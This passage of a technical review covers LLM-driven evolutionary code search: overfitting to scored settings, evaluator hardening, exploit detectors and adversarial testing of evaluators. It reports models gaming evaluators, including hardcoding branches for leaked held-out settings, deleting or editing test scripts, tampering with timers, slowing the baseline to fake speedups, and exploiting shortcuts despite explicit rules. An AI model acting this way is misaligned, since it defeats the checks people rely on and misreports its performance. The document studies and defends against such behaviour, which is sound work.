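Three task descriptions accidentally revealed the held-out setting. One said that the final test of a hash function would use a particular standard variant, and Gemini's kernel contained a branch for it:

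`if (msg_bytes == 32 && rate_bytes == 168 && out_bytes == 256)`

The kernel passed easily, but the test no longer measured how it would cope with a setting it had no special code for.

The last failure mode involves the choice of method. One cryptographic calculation assigns points to numbered buckets. The points were spread evenly in the scored data, but a single bucket received about 38% of them in the held-out data. Opus's kernel stored matches in a list with room for 1,024, based on a comment estimating about two per chunk of data, and used a slow procedure when the list overflowed. Its speedup fell from 8.36 to 1.18, which narrowly counts as carrying over to the held-out data. Gemini's kernel assigned one thread to each bucket, so all the other threads had to wait for the one with the crowded bucket.

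Averaging scores across sizes helped some of these programs win. On a simulation of magnetism, a kernel written by Opus was 4% slower than the original at the two larger scored sizes, but the search promoted it because it was faster at the smallest. It was also slower than the original at the held-out size.

### What happened when the leak was closed

Gallego reran the three leaky tasks with all three models, once with the leaked details and once without. With the leak, four of the nine kernels had special code for the held-out setting. Without the leak, that code disappeared in all four cases. GPT-5.5 did add a branch for the held-out length in one task where that length is a published standard, but it also optimised the other lengths, and the gain carried over.

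Closing the leak raised the number of kernels that passed only from seven to eight of the nine. On one task, GPT-5.5's held-out speedup fell from 2.31 to 0.68, which Gallego interprets as a failure that the leak had hidden. But on the same task, Opus produced wrong output with the leak and a speedup of 2.29 without it. Each figure comes from a single run, so the experiment is weak evidence about the leak's effect on held-out speed, though it is good evidence that the leak caused the special branches.

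The main results have similar limits. All the runs used one type of chip, the Apple M1 Pro, with one run for each pairing of task and model. Because there were only 53 wins, the true failure rate could plausibly be anywhere from 20% to 44%. *Metal-Sci* warns that held-out speeds can shift considerably between sessions as the chip heats up. Gallego measured the scientific kernels in a single session for this reason, but losses of 3% to 6% may still be noise. A language model sorted the cases into failure modes, and a second model agreed with it on 15 of 21 cases.

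Gallego repeated three of Opus's runs. The hash chain's gain carried over again. The proof step lost 11% on the held-out setting, almost the same as before, although the new kernel had no branch for *d*. This time the search had optimised the arithmetic only for the scored prime. The binary multiplication task produced no win, so its threefold slowdown has still been observed only once.

Gallego attributes the failures to selection pressure, which is plausible because only the scored settings affected which programs survived. But the study did not compare the evolved kernels with kernels written in one attempt. The models could see the scored settings in their feedback, and programmers often write a fast path for common cases, so some of the tuning might have appeared without selection.

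The study's most useful lesson for engineers is how to choose held-out cases. A held-out test is weak if its values are predictable, as standard parameters and power-of-two sizes were, and Gallego supports this point with a theorem. Grid sizes of 192 and 1,536 did catch overfitted kernels, because those kernels had been tuned for powers of two, and changing the data distribution worked too. The held-out test also has to measure speed, because most of the tuned kernels gave correct output but ran slowly. A text search for conditions such as `d == 2u` is easy to add, but it would have missed both the binary multiplication routine and the wrong constant.

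### Public and private scores in programming contests

AtCoder, a Japanese contest site, ranks programs for hard optimisation problems on private test cases, which can be used to check the results of a search that sees only the public cases. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) recorded 121 runs of four evolutionary systems, including OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve, on contest problems and mathematical tasks, with 100 rounds per run. For 30 pairings of a system with a contest problem, it compared the starting program with the program that scored best on the public cases, using the private cases.

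Of the 30 winners, only nine improved on the private cases, while nine got worse and twelve stayed the same. Most of the losses were under 70 of AtCoder's rating points, but three were 489, 1,610 and 1,995 points. On one problem, OpenEvolve gained 1,606 points while ShinkaEvolve lost 1,610. On another, three of the four systems overfitted. Pelleriti and colleagues conclude that the problem predicts overfitting better than the system does, although 30 pairings is a small sample for that comparison.

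Gains carried over in 30% of these pairings, compared with 70% in Gallego's experiment. The tasks and definitions of success differ too much to treat either figure as a general rate.

Tuning the numbers in a program could easily make it fit the scored cases and no others. In the recorded runs, the most common type of edit changed numbers, such as step sizes and thresholds, and left the method alone. In one run, the search replaced a setting of 0.99992 with 0.99988, restored it a few rounds later, and then did the same again. The researchers also took 15 programs from the middle of runs and adjusted only their numbers with a standard tuning method. With 24 evaluations each, 13 of them matched or beat their run's final winner. The study doesn't test whether numbers chosen this way caused the losses on AtCoder's private cases.

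Pelleriti and colleagues also went back to 36 moments when a search had found a new best program and sent the same prompt to a model ten more times. The replies almost never contained the same program, though they typically reached about three quarters of the original score. A held-out test of one winner is therefore weak evidence about the next, even if engineers repeat the search with the same settings, so they have to test each winner before they use it.

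## Protecting the evaluator from the programs it scores

An evaluator runs code that nobody has reviewed, often thousands of times, and the search builds on whatever scores best. Its designers should treat every candidate as hostile, even though most are only buggy. Google Cloud's *Logical architecture of an evaluation harness for AlphaEvolve* describes three gates. Validation inspects the code without running its main logic, verification runs it in isolation on correctness tests, and evaluation measures its performance. A candidate that fails validation skips the other two gates and gets a flat penalty such as −10¹².

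### Checks before the candidate runs

The earliest defence is to limit which lines the language model may edit. Cheng and colleagues saw more exploits with whole-file rewrites than with small edits, but they give two examples and no counts, so the size of the effect is unknown. They would still allow whole-file rewrites when the search needs more variety, provided engineers have first removed any code that the search does not need to change.

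Comment markers alone don't restrict edits to the permitted blocks, as the cache-policy search showed. Google Cloud's *Reward hacking prevention* therefore advises comparing everything outside those blocks with the original, either as text or as a syntax tree, the structure a compiler builds from code. This comparison would have caught only the second of the two cache exploits, because the first was inside a permitted block.

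A program can also alter a locked function while running, without changing the source text. To make this harder, Google Cloud recommends giving no score to Python candidates that use `sys`, `os`, `inspect`, `eval`, `exec`, `getattr` or `setattr`. These give access to the operating system and the interpreter, run text as code, or read and change parts of other objects by name. Checking for listed names is easy, but the list is always incomplete because Python offers other ways to do the same things. *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* (2026) describes a GPU kernel search that also checks what the code does, rejecting kernels that hand the whole calculation to an existing library and candidates that modify the timing functions or the evaluation code.

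Jin, Hendryx and Nath (2025), in *Progress over Points*, let the model writing the programs edit anything, then overwrote the critical parts just before each run. They used a modified OpenEvolve to look for faster ways to train a small language model. The evaluator inserted its own training data, validation data, sequence length and loss function, so a candidate gained nothing by changing them. This also discarded any real improvement to the loss function. The best evolved program still finished training in 172.7 seconds, against 175.2 for the existing record.

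### Keeping the answers and the timer out of reach

Once the candidate runs, the evaluator needs to keep the correct answers and the clock in a separate process. The operating system gives each process its own memory, so code in one can't ordinarily read or change data in another. *RealisticTritonBench* (2026), a benchmark for GPU kernels, runs its timer and accuracy checker in processes that the generated kernel can't reach. In *Evo-Bench* (2026), a model improves the software around an AI agent. The model may read past results, including expected answers, but may write only to its own area, and the scoring code stays on the host machine.

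Google Cloud also recommends putting the scoring logic in a file that the language model never sees. This only partly hides the logic, because its design feeds failure logs into later prompts. Those logs help the model fix ordinary errors, but they also reveal what the checks reject.

Two processes can still share a GPU, whose memory may hold a correct answer left over from the baseline's run. The evaluator can overwrite that memory before the candidate runs, or compute the correct answer only after the candidate has finished. Even a protected timer can miss work, because GPUs run several queues at once and the timer may cover only one. *SOL-ExecBench* (2026) checks for work hidden in other queues and for tampering with the timer.

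Isolation doesn't help when the scoring rule is wrong. In *Harmony Harness* (2026), a search over agent software reached a perfect score on 30 secure-coding tasks where the original software scored 46.7. The search could not rewrite the scorer or the tests, but the score was false because the rule for accepting new versions was faulty.

### Fixed seeds and fresh inputs

Many evaluators generate random test inputs from a seed, a number that determines the whole sequence. Google Cloud recommends fixed seeds so that the same program always gets the same score. But if the inputs never change, a program can raise its score by storing the answers.

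Kernel benchmarks increasingly use fresh inputs. In one task from *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (2026), the evaluator refills the inputs and checks the output at every timed call, which stopped kernels from reusing a stored output. *CANN Bench* (2026), a benchmark for Huawei's AI chips, keeps some test cases hidden and can also refresh the inputs.

Fresh inputs make scores noisier, which can mislead the search. In one case study, Cheng and colleagues used a network simulator that varied when data began to flow, so identical code got different scores. GEPA, one of the search systems they tested, rejected 89% to 97% of proposed programs on this task, which they attribute partly to valid proposals losing noisy comparisons.

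An evaluator can get most of both benefits by drawing a new secret seed for each round and using it for every program in that round, including the parents. The gain comes from comparing programs on the same inputs. If *A* and *B* are the scores of two programs, the variance of the difference is

$$\mathrm{Var}(A-B) = \mathrm{Var}(A) + \mathrm{Var}(B) - 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(A,B)$$

Suppose two programs' scores each have a standard deviation of 5 points, and their correlation on shared inputs is 0.9 because hard inputs are hard for both programs. The difference between the scores has a standard deviation of 7.1 points with separate inputs and 2.2 with shared inputs. To share inputs, the evaluator must rescore the parents every round, which takes computing time. It should also record the seeds so that engineers can replay any result.

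Google Cloud's solution is to keep the seeds fixed and validate the winning programs on held-out data after the search. This can stop a memorising program from being deployed, but the search may already have used its whole budget on one.

Speed tests need varied inputs, as correctness tests do. The robust-kbench benchmark from Lange and colleagues checks that each kernel's outputs match PyTorch's to within 0.00001 across several input sizes, starting weights and random seeds. One task, for example, uses batches of 4 and 64 items and input widths of 128 and 4,096. However, the search for faster kernels measured speed at only one size. Kernels for two simple operations lost performance at sizes the search hadn't used, while a kernel for a more complex block of an image-recognition network kept its advantage.

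### Output checks, penalties and repeated runs

The evaluator also has to check every property that the specification requires of the output, because output checks can't catch violations of a requirement their author forgot to include. Poudel and colleagues fixed their cache evaluator with one such check, `len(kept_indices) == cache_budget`, which fails if a policy keeps the wrong number of tokens. *CANN Bench* requires complete arrays with the expected structure before it accepts any result for correctness or speed, so a kernel can't pass by returning an object that defers the computation.

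How a failed check affects the score matters as well. Google Cloud's *Evaluator implementation patterns* recommends partial credit, so that a program passing four tests out of five gets 0.8 and the search can tell that it is nearly right. It also recommends expressing even hard constraints as penalties that shrink as a program gets closer to meeting them. Yet Google Cloud warns that a search may learn to ignore such penalties. If the score is *S* − *wP*, where *P* measures the violation and *w* is its weight, breaking the rule pays whenever

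$$\Delta S > wP$$

Here Δ*S* is the performance gained by breaking it. With a weight of 100,000, a program that fails one test in five loses only 20,000 points, while exploits have produced scores in the billions. Raising the weight, as Google Cloud suggests, works only if *S* has a limit. A safer rule is to ignore performance until a program passes every required check, and to rank failing programs below all valid ones by how many checks they pass. No speedup can then make up for a wrong answer, and the search still has partial credit to guide it.

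Repeated runs expose programs that succeed by luck. Google Cloud advises running each candidate twice on the same input and requiring identical output. A program that stores its first answer passes this check, so the evaluator should also repeat the test with changed inputs. A legitimate program that uses randomness will fail unless the evaluator controls its seed.

Repeated runs also make the timing more reliable. Lange and colleagues run each kernel 25 times to warm up the chip, then average 2,000 timed runs. *SOL-ExecBench* clears a 256-megabyte cache buffer before each timed run so that a kernel can't benefit from data left by the previous run. For noisy evaluators, Cheng and colleagues prefer the median, which a few outliers barely affect.

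### Results that are too good

The last check is whether the result is possible. Google Cloud treats a run that ends within microseconds as a sign that the program probably returned a stored answer. That is sensible for a scheduling algorithm, but a legitimate GPU kernel may take only microseconds, so the threshold must depend on the task. *SOL-ExecBench* bases it on the fastest speed the hardware allows and scores each kernel against that speed.

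Mathematical problems often have limits of this kind too. Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada (2026), in *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents*, evolved programs that place 26 circles in a square with sides of length 1 without overlaps. The score is the sum of the radii. The best human result is 2.634, but some of their searches reported scores above 10¹⁰. The circles can't cover more than the square's area of 1, so

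$$\pi \sum r_i^2 \le 1 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \sum r_i \le \sqrt{26 \sum r_i^2} \le \sqrt{26/\pi} \approx 2.88$$

Any higher score is false. Ishibashi and colleagues applied a similar cut-off after the search, discarding scores above 3. A limit like this can't catch a false score of 2.7, which would look like a record.

Protecting the evaluator also doesn't catch a weak baseline. On Nvidia's H100 chip, one of Lange and colleagues' kernels was 12.5 times as fast as PyTorch in its ordinary mode, but less than a fifth as fast as PyTorch in its compiled mode. The first measurement was accurate, but an engineer who saw only that comparison would have replaced a faster program with a slower one.

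### Detecting the exploits that get through

Engineers can also look for exploits in the finished programs. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2026) compared three detectors on 154 hard programming-contest problems. They gave AI coding agents a folder with test cases and a test script that the agents could edit, but withheld 30% of the cases, up to ten. The programs weren't evolved, but an evolutionary search could use the same detectors.

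The held-out tests flagged 14 programs that had passed all the visible tests. On inspection, seven were exploits, three used shortcuts that don't solve the general problem, and four were genuine attempts to solve the problem that were too slow or missed an edge case. Three other shortcut programs passed both sets of tests because the held-out tests didn't cover enough of the problem. For evolved code, rejecting a genuine attempt that fails a held-out test is no loss, because the program is still wrong.

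A detector for edited test files flagged only Google's agent, which deleted the test script in five cases and changed it in one. All six programs were correct. The detector proves that a file changed, which is good reason to discard a score, but it doesn't show whether the program works. It also misses answers written directly into the program.

The third detector was a language model that read the problem and the submitted program and judged whether the program was an exploit. Gabor and colleagues tested several such judges on 308 submissions, including 12 that human reviewers had confirmed as exploits.

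| Judge | False alarms among 296 others | Missed among 12 exploits |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3 (1%) | 2 (17%) |
| GPT-4.1 | 2 (0.7%) | 2 (17%) |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 1 (0.3%) | 3 (25%) |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2 (0.7%) | 6 (50%) |

The differences among the top three mean little because there were only 12 exploits. The miss rates may also be too low, because the reviewers read few of the programs that no detector had flagged. Most errors by the stronger judges involved problems whose tests were faulty or too strict.

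Even a 1% false-alarm rate matters when exploits are rare. If 10 candidates in 1,000 are exploits, a judge with GPT-5's error rates catches about 8 of them and flags about 10 legitimate programs. METR found a false-alarm rate of 4.6% on more complex tasks, which would raise the number of legitimate programs flagged to about 46. Missed exploits are more serious, because selection favours them. If a search produces ten exploits and the judge has an independent one-in-six chance of missing each, it will miss at least one 84% of the time.

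Newer judges are still less accurate on long records. In *RH-Detect* (2026), which pools several collections of exploits, the best models were more than 93% accurate overall. The four strongest were 11 to 16 percentage points less accurate on the two collections with long records of agents using tools. A judge may therefore be more accurate on a short evolved function than on the full history of the agent that wrote it.

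In Vesper, a system by Ishibashi and colleagues, a separate agent reviews each program after scoring and bars suspected exploits from becoming parents. When GPT-5.2-Codex wrote the programs, the reviewer flagged 7.8% of them in one configuration and 16.6% in another. When the smaller GPT-5.1-Codex-mini wrote them, it flagged none. Ishibashi and colleagues conclude that more capable models exploit evaluators more often. That is plausible, and only the larger model produced scores above 10¹⁰, but the comparison covers two models, one problem and two runs per configuration. The reviewer was also GPT-5.1-Codex-mini, so in the runs with the smaller model it was reviewing programs written by the same model.

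The paper doesn't report how often the reviewer was wrong, and whether it helped the search is unclear. The larger model's best score was 2.63599 both with and without the reviewer, once impossible scores were discarded. The smaller model did slightly worse with the reviewer, which used part of a fixed budget. On this problem, the cut-off of 3 did as well as the agent and took almost no compute. A reviewing agent is more useful where no such limit exists.

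### Why instructions are weak protection

Telling the language model not to exploit the evaluator takes little work but doesn't reliably stop it. *BAITBENCH* (2026) planted optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks and gave agents the tasks with and without an explicit rule against exploiting them. With the rule, the average exploitation rate across all seven models fell from 60% to 54%. GPT-5.4's rate fell from 62% to 38%. Claude Opus's fell from 79% to 73% and DeepSeek's rose from 51% to 59%, though both changes are within the margins of error.

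Instructions are even less effective in evolutionary search because it makes so many attempts. If one edit in a thousand would exploit a flaw, as in the earlier example, an instruction as effective as the one given to GPT-5.4 would cut that chance by about 40%, but a run of 6,000 edits would still have a 97% chance of exploiting the flaw at least once. Instructions also do little to prevent accidental exploits.

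NIST, the US standards agency, judges an evaluation by whether a solution violated the evaluator's intent, regardless of what the model understood. Its guidance still recommends writing clear rules in the prompt, closing loopholes, and reviewing records of what the models did. *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* likewise includes instructions in its kernel search but doesn't treat them as enforcement.

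### Attacking the evaluator before the search does

All these defences depend on someone anticipating the exploit. In *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026) had language models look for exploits in advance. They first asked three leading models to pass 1,968 tasks from five benchmarks for AI agents without doing the work. The models saw the task descriptions but not the evaluators' code, and they found exploits in 323 tasks (16%).

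The researchers then automated the repairs with a loop of three roles:

1. A hacker gets up to three attempts to earn full marks without solving the task.
2. If it succeeds, a fixer changes the evaluator to reject the exploit.
3. A solver attempts the task honestly, and the change stays only if the solver still passes.

The loop repeats up to ten times. The hacker may read the evaluator's code, and fixers share their repairs across tasks that use the same scoring software. Both the hacker and the fixer were Gemini 3 Flash, a fairly small model. The researchers then tested the repaired evaluators against stronger models that couldn't see the evaluators' code.

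On KernelBench, they collected 15 published exploit strategies and had Gemini 3.1 Pro carry them out, then had it attack without hints.

| KernelBench evaluator | Published exploits that worked | Unaided attacks that worked | Honest kernels accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 62% | 76% | 98% |
| Hacker without code access, no sharing | 52% | 20% | 98% |
| Full loop, unadjusted | 0% | 0% | 0% |
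| Full loop, over-strict checks relaxed | 0% | 0% | 98% |

The third row shows why the solver matters. To save compute, the researchers had replaced the solver on KernelBench with one fixed reference solution. That solution didn't use the standard PyTorch function for loading custom kernels, so nobody noticed when the fixers blocked that function. The final evaluator stopped every attack by rejecting everything. A further repair relaxed two defences, including a form of process isolation that broke some honest kernels.

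The hacker was much more effective when it could read the scoring code. In one case, the code showed that the score was the baseline's running time divided by the kernel's, so the hacker slowed the baseline down and got a reported speedup of 93,862 times. It never found this exploit in 49 attacks on the same task without code access. Engineers who hide their scoring code from the search should therefore still show it to whoever tests the evaluator.

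The 0% figures are limited because an attack counted as successful only if it reported a speedup of at least 12 times. An exploit that gave a slow kernel an apparent twofold speedup would have counted as a failed attack, yet it could easily win an evolutionary search.

Repair was less successful on 77 varied command-line tasks from Terminal Bench. The success rate of unaided attacks by Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 39% to 17%, but that of exploits devised by people fell only from 50% to 39%. The repaired evaluators also accepted fewer honest attempts, down from 76.1% to 65.2%, even though this run used a real solver. On one task, a new check compared a program's internal calculations with a reference and rejected legitimate solutions that had changed the formula. In an evolutionary search, such strict checks could discard the unusual programs that the search is meant to find.

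Zhong and colleagues point out that the loop can fix only the flaws its hacker finds, and some tasks leave no evidence to check. In one task, the agent had to erase a file securely by overwriting it several times. Inside the test environment, a file erased this way looks the same as one that was simply deleted, so no change to the scoring code could tell them apart.

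## Searching for inputs on which an evolved program fails

Even a well-protected evaluator scores programs on a limited set of cases, so engineers still have to look for failures outside that set. Each test needs an input and an oracle, which is a way to decide whether the program behaved correctly on that input. The main methods differ in how they choose inputs and what they use as an oracle. A database scheduler can serve as an example for all of them.

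The scheduler decides the order in which to run a batch of transactions, each of which reads and writes certain records. Two transactions that write the same record can't run at once, so a bad order leaves many of them waiting. The existing scheduler builds the order by repeatedly picking a few of the remaining transactions at random and appending the one that would add the least time. Cheng and colleagues evolved a replacement that did 60% better on batches known in advance.

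### Ways to test an evolved scheduler

Fuzzing runs a program on many automatically generated inputs. For a program that processes transactions, a random fuzzer draws the number of transactions and the records they touch from permitted ranges. The usual oracle, or test for failure, is whether the program crashes or hangs. This test doesn't require knowing the right answer, but it doesn't detect wrong answers. Random inputs also tend to miss failures that need an unusual combination of values. Karimi, Rouhana and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Heuristic Algorithm Design with LLMs*, studied a Microsoft rule that fixes the routes of small traffic demands before it places the large ones. The rule does well on most traffic but can lose 30% of its performance when a few large demands share a bottleneck with many small ones.

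A coverage-guided fuzzer records which parts of the program each input executes. When an input reaches new code, the fuzzer keeps it and modifies it further, gradually reaching rarely used branches. If the evolved scheduler has special code for batches without conflicts, coverage guidance makes the fuzzer more likely to run it. The fuzzer still needs a good oracle to recognize wrong output. In Gallego's table-lookup kernel, coverage guidance would probably have led to the line with the wrong constant, but that line returned wrong numbers without crashing, so checking only for crashes would have missed the error.

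Property-based testing checks a program's outputs against rules taken from its specification. For example, a schedule must contain every transaction exactly once, and it should never take longer than running the transactions one after another. The engineer writes these rules as code, and a library such as Hypothesis generates batches of transactions that might break them. When a batch breaks a rule, the library tries smaller versions of it, and may reduce a failing batch of 400 transactions to one of three. Rules like these can't distinguish a good schedule from a mediocre one.

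Metamorphic testing checks how the output changes when the input changes in a known way, so the tester doesn't need to know the right output for either input. If the tester renames all the records consistently, the conflicts stay the same, and the schedule should take just as long. If every transaction takes twice as long, the schedule should too. Some relations hold for the best possible schedule but not for a practical scheduler. Removing a transaction can't make the best schedule longer, but it can make a step-by-step scheduler choose differently and produce a longer one. A tester who counted every such case as a failure would reject sound programs.

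Differential testing runs two programs on the same input and compares the results. For an evolved scheduler, the obvious second program is the baseline, which already exists and can serve as an oracle for speed, memory and quality as well as correctness. If the baseline takes 10 milliseconds on a batch and the evolved scheduler takes a minute, something is wrong, even if the ideal time is unknown.

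All of these methods find failures by running the program on one input after another. A logic solver can sometimes derive a counterexample from the code instead. For a policy, the search has to cover whole simulated episodes.

### How AIChilles searches

Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AICHILLES*, built a differential tester for evolved programs. It takes a baseline program *P* and an evolved program *P′*, and looks for a permitted workload *w* on which *P′* does worse. On each workload, *P* has a solution quality *q*, a running time *t* and a peak memory use *m*, and *P′* has *q′*, *t′* and *m′*. The symbol ⊥ stands for a crash or an invalid result. A workload exposes a weakness if it meets any of four conditions:

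| Weakness | Condition |
|---|---|
| Correctness | $P'(w) \to \bot$ and $P(w) \not\to \bot$ |
| Time | $t' > F_t \cdot t$ |
| Memory | $m' > F_m \cdot m$ |
| Quality | $q' < q$ |

The user chooses the factors $F_t$ and $F_m$. If $F_t$ is 2, an evolved scheduler fails when it takes more than twice as long as the original on any permitted workload.

AIChilles first establishes which workloads are permitted, because the rules are often implicit in the code. A parser extracts the constants, default values and literal arguments in the evaluator that describe a workload. A language model then proposes a range for each and adds rules that connect them, for example that a model must fit into the memory of one GPU. A language model given the whole job found different parameters on each attempt. AIChilles tries sample workloads on the baseline and revises the rules if the baseline fails, which never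 took more than one revision.

It then divides its budget equally among four searches, one for each condition. In each search, a language model alters earlier workloads to make that failure more likely. A single model searching for all four tended to find one crash and then produce minor variations of it.

To find varied failures, AIChilles counts how many times each line of the evolved program runs. It skips workloads whose counts repeat those of earlier ones. It sorts the rest into groups with similar counts and, from each group, keeps the workload with the largest gap between the two programs. Ordinary coverage isn't enough here because it records only which code ran, and a scheduler may run the same lines on a small batch and a large one, but millions of times more often on the large one. In the researchers' comparison, using execution counts led to more distinct weaknesses than using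 path coverage or the differences between the workloads themselves.

Finally, AIChilles groups the failing workloads by the function that dominates the evolved program's execution, and counts each group as one weakness. A language model writes an explanation of the cause, but AIChilles uses only the measurements to determine whether there is a weakness. It also saves its workloads and runs the next program evolved for the same task on them.

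### What it found in 30 evolved programs

Zhou and colleagues tested the highest-scoring programs from three search systems, OpenEvolve, AdaEvolve and Engram. Each system ran with two models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.6, on five tasks, giving 30 programs to test. AIChilles found 49 weaknesses in them.

| Type | Weaknesses |
|---|---|
| Time | 25 |
| Memory | 11 |
| Correctness | 7 |
| Quality | 6 |

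Nearly three quarters of the weaknesses involved time or memory. The worst program, a transaction scheduler evolved by AdaEvolve with GPT-5, had five time weaknesses and four memory weaknesses. All six programs for placing language models on GPUs had at least one weakness.

The researchers also ran four other testing methods for the same six hours: a random fuzzer, a fuzzer that altered its most promising workloads, Hypothesis, and a single language-model agent. All used the parameters AIChilles had inferred and the same four conditions, so they differed only in how they chose workloads. The figures are averages of five runs.

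The other testers came closest to matching AIChilles on crashes. AIChilles found up to 12 time weaknesses in the six transaction schedulers, while no other tester found more than three on any task. None of the other testers found any quality weaknesses. Zhou and colleagues explain that a loss of quality often depends on several parameters at once, so changing one at a time may not reveal it. On the model-placement task, AIChilles used 2.4 hours of processor time and $8.95 of model usage. The single agent used 1.2 hours and $10.24, and each of the others used about six hours of processor time.

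The count may favour AIChilles somewhat, because two failures count as distinct if they involve different functions, and AIChilles searches for workloads that exercise the evolved program differently. But this can't explain why the others found no quality weaknesses at all. AIChilles probably misses some quality weaknesses too. The researchers inspected Engram's model-placement program by hand and saw how it could settle on worse placements than the original, but the automated search recorded no quality weakness for any Engram program.

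### A crash in the load balancer

One of the crashes was in a load balancer for a language model's experts. The original program adds copies of experts one at a time. Each time, it divides each expert's load by its current number of copies and gives the new copy to the expert with the highest result.

AdaEvolve, with Claude Opus 4.6, evolved a version that hands out copies in batches of up to 20. For each batch it calculates the loads once and lists the busiest experts, then works down the list. AIChilles tried it with 8 experts and 288 copies. The program could list only 8 experts, but its loop still ran 20 times. In simplified form:

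```
busiest = top_experts(load, min(20, 8))   # 8 entries
for j in range(20):
    expert = busiest[j]                   # no entry at j = 8
```

Positions are numbered from zero, so the ninth pass tried to read an entry that didn't exist and the program crashed. This happens whenever a batch is longer than the list of experts. The original program handles this configuration, though an average of 36 copies per expert is odd. The crash is also fairly easy to find, since any tester that combines fewer than 20 experts with many copies will trigger it.

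Batching also reduces quality without any error message. Suppose expert A has a load of 90 and expert B a load of 20, each has one copy, and two more copies are available. The original gives both to A, because after the first one A's load per copy is still 45, more than B's 20. The busiest copy then carries 30. A batch of two gives one copy to each expert, so the busiest copy carries 45. Zhou and colleagues found that the evolved program fell further behind the original as the numbers of experts and layers grew.

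### Programs that become slow or run out of memory

Hidden time and memory regressions usually come from extra work that adds little time or memory at the scored sizes. The original program for placing models on GPUs scans the GPUs once per model and picks the one under the least pressure. OpenEvolve's version scans all the other GPUs each time it considers one. With *M* models and *G* GPUs, this raises the number of steps from about *MG* to about *MG*², which is roughly 8 times the work on 8 GPUs and 64 times the work on 64. Engram's version tries many orderings and then many swaps, and is 456 lines long, compared with 45 for the original. A cluster may have to recompute its placement whenever demand shifts, and it runs on the old placement until the program finishes, so a slow program prolongs the delay.

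The transaction scheduler from AdaEvolve and GPT-5 is a more extreme case. The original program extends a single schedule. The evolved program runs several search methods in turn, compares many partial schedules, and stores every one it scores. It limits its attempts at improvement but resets the count after each success, so it stops only after a run of consecutive failures. In a live database, it could take seconds to order transactions that each take milliseconds, while its stored schedules use memory the database needs.

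How much the extra planning time matters depends on how the program is used. Cheng and colleagues measured their 60% gain on batches known in advance, where a few more seconds may be acceptable. The same program would be a poor choice for transactions that arrive continuously. Engineers can define $F_t$ to allow a large slowdown for overnight work and almost none for a live service.

### Testing inside the search

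Zhou and colleagues also tried to prevent the weaknesses, using AdaEvolve with Claude Opus 4.6. They first added a warning about all four types of weakness to the prompt. The resulting programs still had at least one weakness on every task. For example, the new load balancer no longer crashed or lost quality, but it was too slow on some workloads.

They then ran AIChilles on every candidate for 100 rounds. A candidate with a weakness received a penalty of −100, and the language model received the failing workload as feedback. The penalty presumably replaced the score, because a scheduler with a score of 4,081 could otherwise lose 100 points and still rank first. AIChilles found no weaknesses in the final programs, but most of the gains shrank or disappeared.

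| Task | Original | Evolved | Evolved with warning | Evolved with AIChilles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transaction scheduling | 2,725 | 4,081 | 3,185 | 2,832 |
| Model placement | 21.89 | 26.25 | 24.22 | 21.89 |
| Ordering data for prompts | 0.692 | 0.730 | 0.734 | 0.712 |
| Load balancing | 0.126 | 0.141 | 0.137 | 0.153 |
| Data transfer cost (lower is better) | 626.2 | 627.1 | 627.1 | 627.1 |

The gain in model placement fell from 19% to zero, and the gain in transaction scheduling from 49% to 3.9%. The scheduling drop of 1,249 points is too large to be chance, because repeated searches on that task in Cheng and colleagues' experiments had standard deviations between 90 and 480 points. The load balancer's improvement is less certain, because it is about the size of the usual variation between runs.

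The original gains were real on the workloads the evaluator scored. But on these two tasks, the search achieved most or all of them with programs that were slower, used more memory or gave worse results on other permitted workloads, and the score didn't include those drawbacks. A 49% gain therefore doesn't measure how much better the scheduler would be in use.

The 3.9% gain is not necessarily the most that was available. AIChilles rejects a candidate for one regression on any permitted workload, however unlikely that workload is in practice. A search with a larger budget, or with looser limits on time and memory, might keep more of the gain.

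The tester that found no failures in the final programs was also used to select them, so selection may have favoured programs that evade it, as it did with Ofria's self-copying programs. To rule this out, engineers would have to test the final programs with a different tool, or at least search much longer for inputs that make them fail.

### Faults that the baseline shares

Differential testing finds nothing when both programs fail in the same way. Shared faults are common in evolved programs because evolution usually starts from the baseline's code, and any bug that no edit touches stays in both. AIChilles also excludes some of these faults by design. If the baseline crashes on a sample workload, the tool treats the workload as not permitted and narrows its search to match. The tests would therefore leave out a legitimate batch of transactions that crashed both schedulers.

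A baseline can also perform badly without crashing. *Robustness Starts with the Objective* (Karimi, Bostandoost and colleagues, 2026) cites a traffic pattern on which a routing program used at Microsoft carried 40% less traffic than the best possible routing. A replacement that carried 39% less than the best possible routing would count as an improvement over that baseline.

Comparing an evolved program's answers with the best possible ones would expose its failures, but finding the best answer can take minutes or hours even for small problems. Karimi, Bostandoost and colleagues tried evolving programs to reduce the largest gap found between the two on small problems, but the results didn't always carry over to large ones. On one packing task, programs evolved this way did worse than the baseline on 11% of large workloads, compared with 0.08% for programs scored directly against the baseline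 on a range of workloads.

Checking properties and metamorphic relations is a defence that takes less work because it doesn't depend on the baseline. If both schedulers silently drop one of two identical transactions, a differential test misses the fault, but checking that every transaction appears exactly once reveals it. A thorough test would combine the baseline comparison with at least a few rules taken from the specification.

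### Evolving the tests as well

A fixed set of hard tests loses its value once programs have adapted to it. In *Co-evolving Parasites Improve Simulated Evolution as an Optimization Procedure*, Hillis (1990) therefore evolved the tests too. He wanted small sorting networks, which sort a list through a fixed sequence of comparisons. At first he scored each network on the share of test lists it sorted. The networks soon sorted most lists, so most tests no longer separated better networks from worse ones, and the search got stuck.

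Hillis then added a second population of test lists. A network scored points for each list it sorted, and a list scored points for each network that failed to sort it. Lists that every network could sort died out, and the remaining lists tested the current networks' weaknesses. *A review of landmark articles in the field of co-evolutionary computing* (Casas, 2015) credits Hillis with the first use of this idea but criticises his paper for presenting few measurements. Hillis's paper is therefore better evidence that the method can work than of how much it helps.

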